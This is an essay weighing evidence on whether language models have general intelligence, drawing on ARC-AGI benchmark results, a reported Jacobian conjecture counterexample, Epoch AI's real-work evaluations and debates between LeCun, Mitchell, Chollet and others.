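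Mitchell told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that language models do not yet have the models of the world that people use to handle new situations. But she believes that human generality comes more from society than from individual minds. If so, it is hard to compare one model with one person, because the person has had teachers and can ask a colleague. *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that she now calls AI an "alien intelligence" and wants researchers to study it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals.

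Some readers of Leiter Reports explained the failures more simply, saying that language models can only interpolate, or fill in gaps between cases they have seen, and cannot extrapolate beyond them. Another reader, citing a paper that LeCun co-wrote, replied that this distinction breaks down when cases have many features. Suppose a new case has a 90% chance of falling within the range of earlier cases on any one feature. With two independent features, it falls within both ranges 81% of the time. With a hundred, it falls within all of them about once in 38,000 cases. Almost every new case then requires extrapolation, including the ones the models get right.

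### Unfamiliar games

Chollet designed a series of tests to measure what LeCun asks for. The first, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. A solver sees a few examples of grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Models scored about 54% in a 2024 competition and as much as 88% soon afterwards.

But a model can get the right answer from the wrong rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 480 easier puzzles of the same type, asking for the rule as well as the answer. OpenAI's o3 got 77% right when the puzzles were given as text, with a number for each colour, while people who saw them as pictures got 73%.

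The best models, however, relied on unintended rules much more often than people did. In one puzzle, the objects at the top and bottom of the grid disappear, and a person gave this as the rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test.

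With pictures, accuracy understated the models' ability to abstract. The accuracy of o3 dropped to about 6%, or 29% when it could write programs to help, but many of the models' rules still captured the right idea. The models had trouble seeing the grid and drawing the answer. A score can therefore make a model look more or less capable of abstraction than it is. These models date from 2025. *PotARCin* (2026) introduces a stricter test, which checks each rule in five ways and includes 50 new handmade puzzles, so that a model can't pass by only producing the right grid.

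The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces puzzles with small interactive environments, like video games without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal and work out what each action does. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so trying everything earns a low score. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* reported that people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%.

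By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

These scores are hard to explain as recitation, because nobody had described the environments to the models. But the developers had known the format for eight months and could have trained their models on similar games, which would have made the test less novel in November than in March. Astra gained thirty points from the adapted setup with no change to the model, so the improvement came from the software around it. We would expect this if the model were powerful but worked better with the right supporting software.

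### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

Early in 2026, sceptics had a reasonable answer to people impressed by AI mathematics. Marcus and two co-authors pointed out that some of the problems models had solved from the mathematician Paul Erdős's long list were obscure and not especially deep. They thought the models had recombined known techniques.

This answer doesn't fit the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem from 1939. It concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such rule turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), so (1, 2) becomes (5, 2). Another rule of the same type undoes it by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks a small area around each point, and for this rule it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture is that whenever a rule's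 determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another rule of this type can undo it.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with the model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false for lists of three or more numbers. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. For example, if we consider only rules for three numbers that multiply at most five of them together at a time, counting repeats, and use only −1, 0 and 1 as coefficients, each rule has 168 coefficients. There are then 3¹⁶⁸, or about 10⁸⁰, rules to try, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

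A learner that simply generalised from the settled cases would have wrongly predicted that the conjecture was true, because the rule could be undone in every one of them.

Induction can help in a less direct way. After many attempts, a mathematician has a sense of which constructions keep the determinant constant and which don't help. A model rewarded for solving problems can learn something similar and use it to pick a few promising candidates from an enormous number. Calculation, which is deductive, then shows whether a candidate works. So the counterexample is good evidence that learning from past attempts can lead to a surprising discovery when combined with a way to check the results, but not that prediction would be enough without the check.

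By LeCun's standard, this looks like intelligence, since nobody knew the answer and it therefore couldn't have been in the training text. He could object that the model had trained on a great deal of other mathematics, but the people who had tried the problem had studied a great deal of it too. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, said earlier in the year that models still lacked real breakthroughs and the ability to learn from experience, but the breakthroughs now seem to have begun. Chen and colleagues might still want more than one counterexample before placing a model in their superhuman tier.

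### A day at the office

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

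The models made errors of judgment rather than calculation. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, had trouble identifying the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models performed at a contractor's level when analysing a data centre.

A model can help to overturn a famous conjecture and still fail to write a satisfactory research report. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Training probably explains part of this gap, because a program can check a proof or detect that a player has won a game, which lets developers reward millions of successful attempts. But no program can reliably check whether a report has found what matters, and neither can a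 model that rates its own work above better work.

The result shows that a benchmark score can hide a large difference, and it supports Mitchell's complaint, reported in Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence*, that intelligence is much broader than solving tasks. It doesn't show that models lack general intelligence, because most adults would fail Epoch's test too, and Chen and colleagues are right that we shouldn't demand more of machines than of people. But an intelligent person who failed on the first day could learn the job, which present models mostly can't do.

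### Learning from less, and learning on the job

Children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), over 100,000 times as much text. The philosopher Elisa Freschi argued on Daily Nous that the easiest explanation for such a gap is that a baby recognises patterns while a language model learns through sheer quantity.

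The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because a child also sees, touches and moves things, and inherits a brain that evolution has shaped. It also covers only the initial training. A trained model can learn new things quickly, as the scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments and draw conclusions in eight AI research tasks. It used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Mitchell's essay contrasts people, who actively seek information, with models that passively predict the next word. That contrast no longer describes the best systems well, although people still set them the questions.

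So an inefficient learning procedure can produce an efficient learner. As with Chollet's formula, whether we should call the result efficient overall depends on whether we count the original training as experience or as prior knowledge.

Learning on the job is a more serious gap. Dupoux and colleagues say that models learn "essentially nothing" once their developers have released them. A model can use the information it is given, including notes from earlier sessions, but its connection strengths stay fixed. Notes can preserve a client's name or the format of a report, but they are less useful for passing on a feel for which findings matter, which is where Epoch found the models weak.

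Developers eventually use what they have learned to train a new model. Dupoux and colleagues describe this as outsourcing the learning to human experts, but the experts now delegate some of it to AI models. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Most of the learning still happens between one model and the next rather than within a single model.

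### By degrees or at a threshold?

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig, compares language models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but its users could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which earlier calculating machines did not allow. Later computers were far better, but ENIAC was already general. The essay argues that language models are already general too.

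Deutsch also believes in a threshold, which people crossed when they became able to create new explanations of any kind, but he thinks AI is nowhere near it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is a threshold, because even a simple system can achieve some goals in some environments, and no finite system can achieve every goal everywhere. Most human plans, for example, would fail at the bottom of the sea. They compare blaming a language model for failing in a desert without electricity to a dolphin blaming humans for being bad at echolocation. Chen and colleagues agree that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can still recognise clear cases, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't.

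The ENIAC comparison has a weakness. We know exactly what makes a computer universal, and nobody has a similar account of intelligence.

The three positions predict different things:

- If models have already crossed a threshold, their remaining problems should be ones of speed, memory and reliability, and no kind of task should stay out of reach.
- If they have not crossed it, some abilities should stay near zero however much ordinary training they get, and then many should improve together once someone finds the missing ingredient.
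- If generality comes only by degrees, models should improve at different rates in different areas, and even excellent ones should sometimes fail at something easy.

Steady progress can produce a jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3 without crossing a threshold, because small slips add up over a long task, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. If an environment takes 100 correct steps in a row, raising a player's accuracy on each step from 95% to 99.5% raises its chance of finishing from about 0.6% to 61%. The slower progress on open-ended work and the odd mistakes that Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted both fit the view that generality comes by degrees.

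One result better fits the idea of a missing ingredient. In the table by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories while most other scores rose, which is what we would expect of an engine without wings. But this is only one ability, and lacking it did not prevent progress in most of the others. The early aeroplane and the engine therefore each describe part of the evidence. The cannonball comparison has become much harder to defend, because models now do well at some tasks for which nobody had an answer to imitate.

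### Which disagreements are about facts?

Some of these disputes would continue even if everyone agreed on a definition of intelligence. Others would disappear at once.

| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Do current models find general rules in unfamiliar problems? | Testing each rule in several ways, as *PotARCin* does |
| Will more training of the present kind make models good at open-ended work? | Giving later models tasks like Epoch's |
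| Can a model learn a job over several months without engineers retraining it? | Building one and watching it work |
| Is a system intelligent if it has no body or goals of its own? | Choosing a definition |
| Does needing far more text than a child count against a model? | Choosing between skill and the ability to acquire it |

LeCun and Chen's group make different predictions about what language models can become, so later evidence could show that one side was wrong. They also use different standards for intelligence. A model that passed every test in the *Nature* article could still fail LeCun's standard if it had been trained for those tests.

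Tests also can't resolve disagreements between philosophical theories of mind. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the argument in *Nature* to functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. Someone who rejects functionalism could accept every score reported in 2026 and still deny that a machine thinks.

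The answer also depends on which system we mean. A reader of Leiter Reports asked what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent. It could be one conversation, one model or a whole series of models. Astra alone scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, but Astra with software adapted to it scored 100%. A single model learns almost nothing after its release, but the series from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 has learned a great deal, with help from thousands of people. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to Chen and colleagues, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities and concludes that machines have it in one sense and lack it in another. This is a reasonable answer about the word "intelligence", and it becomes informative once we specify which abilities we mean and which system has them.
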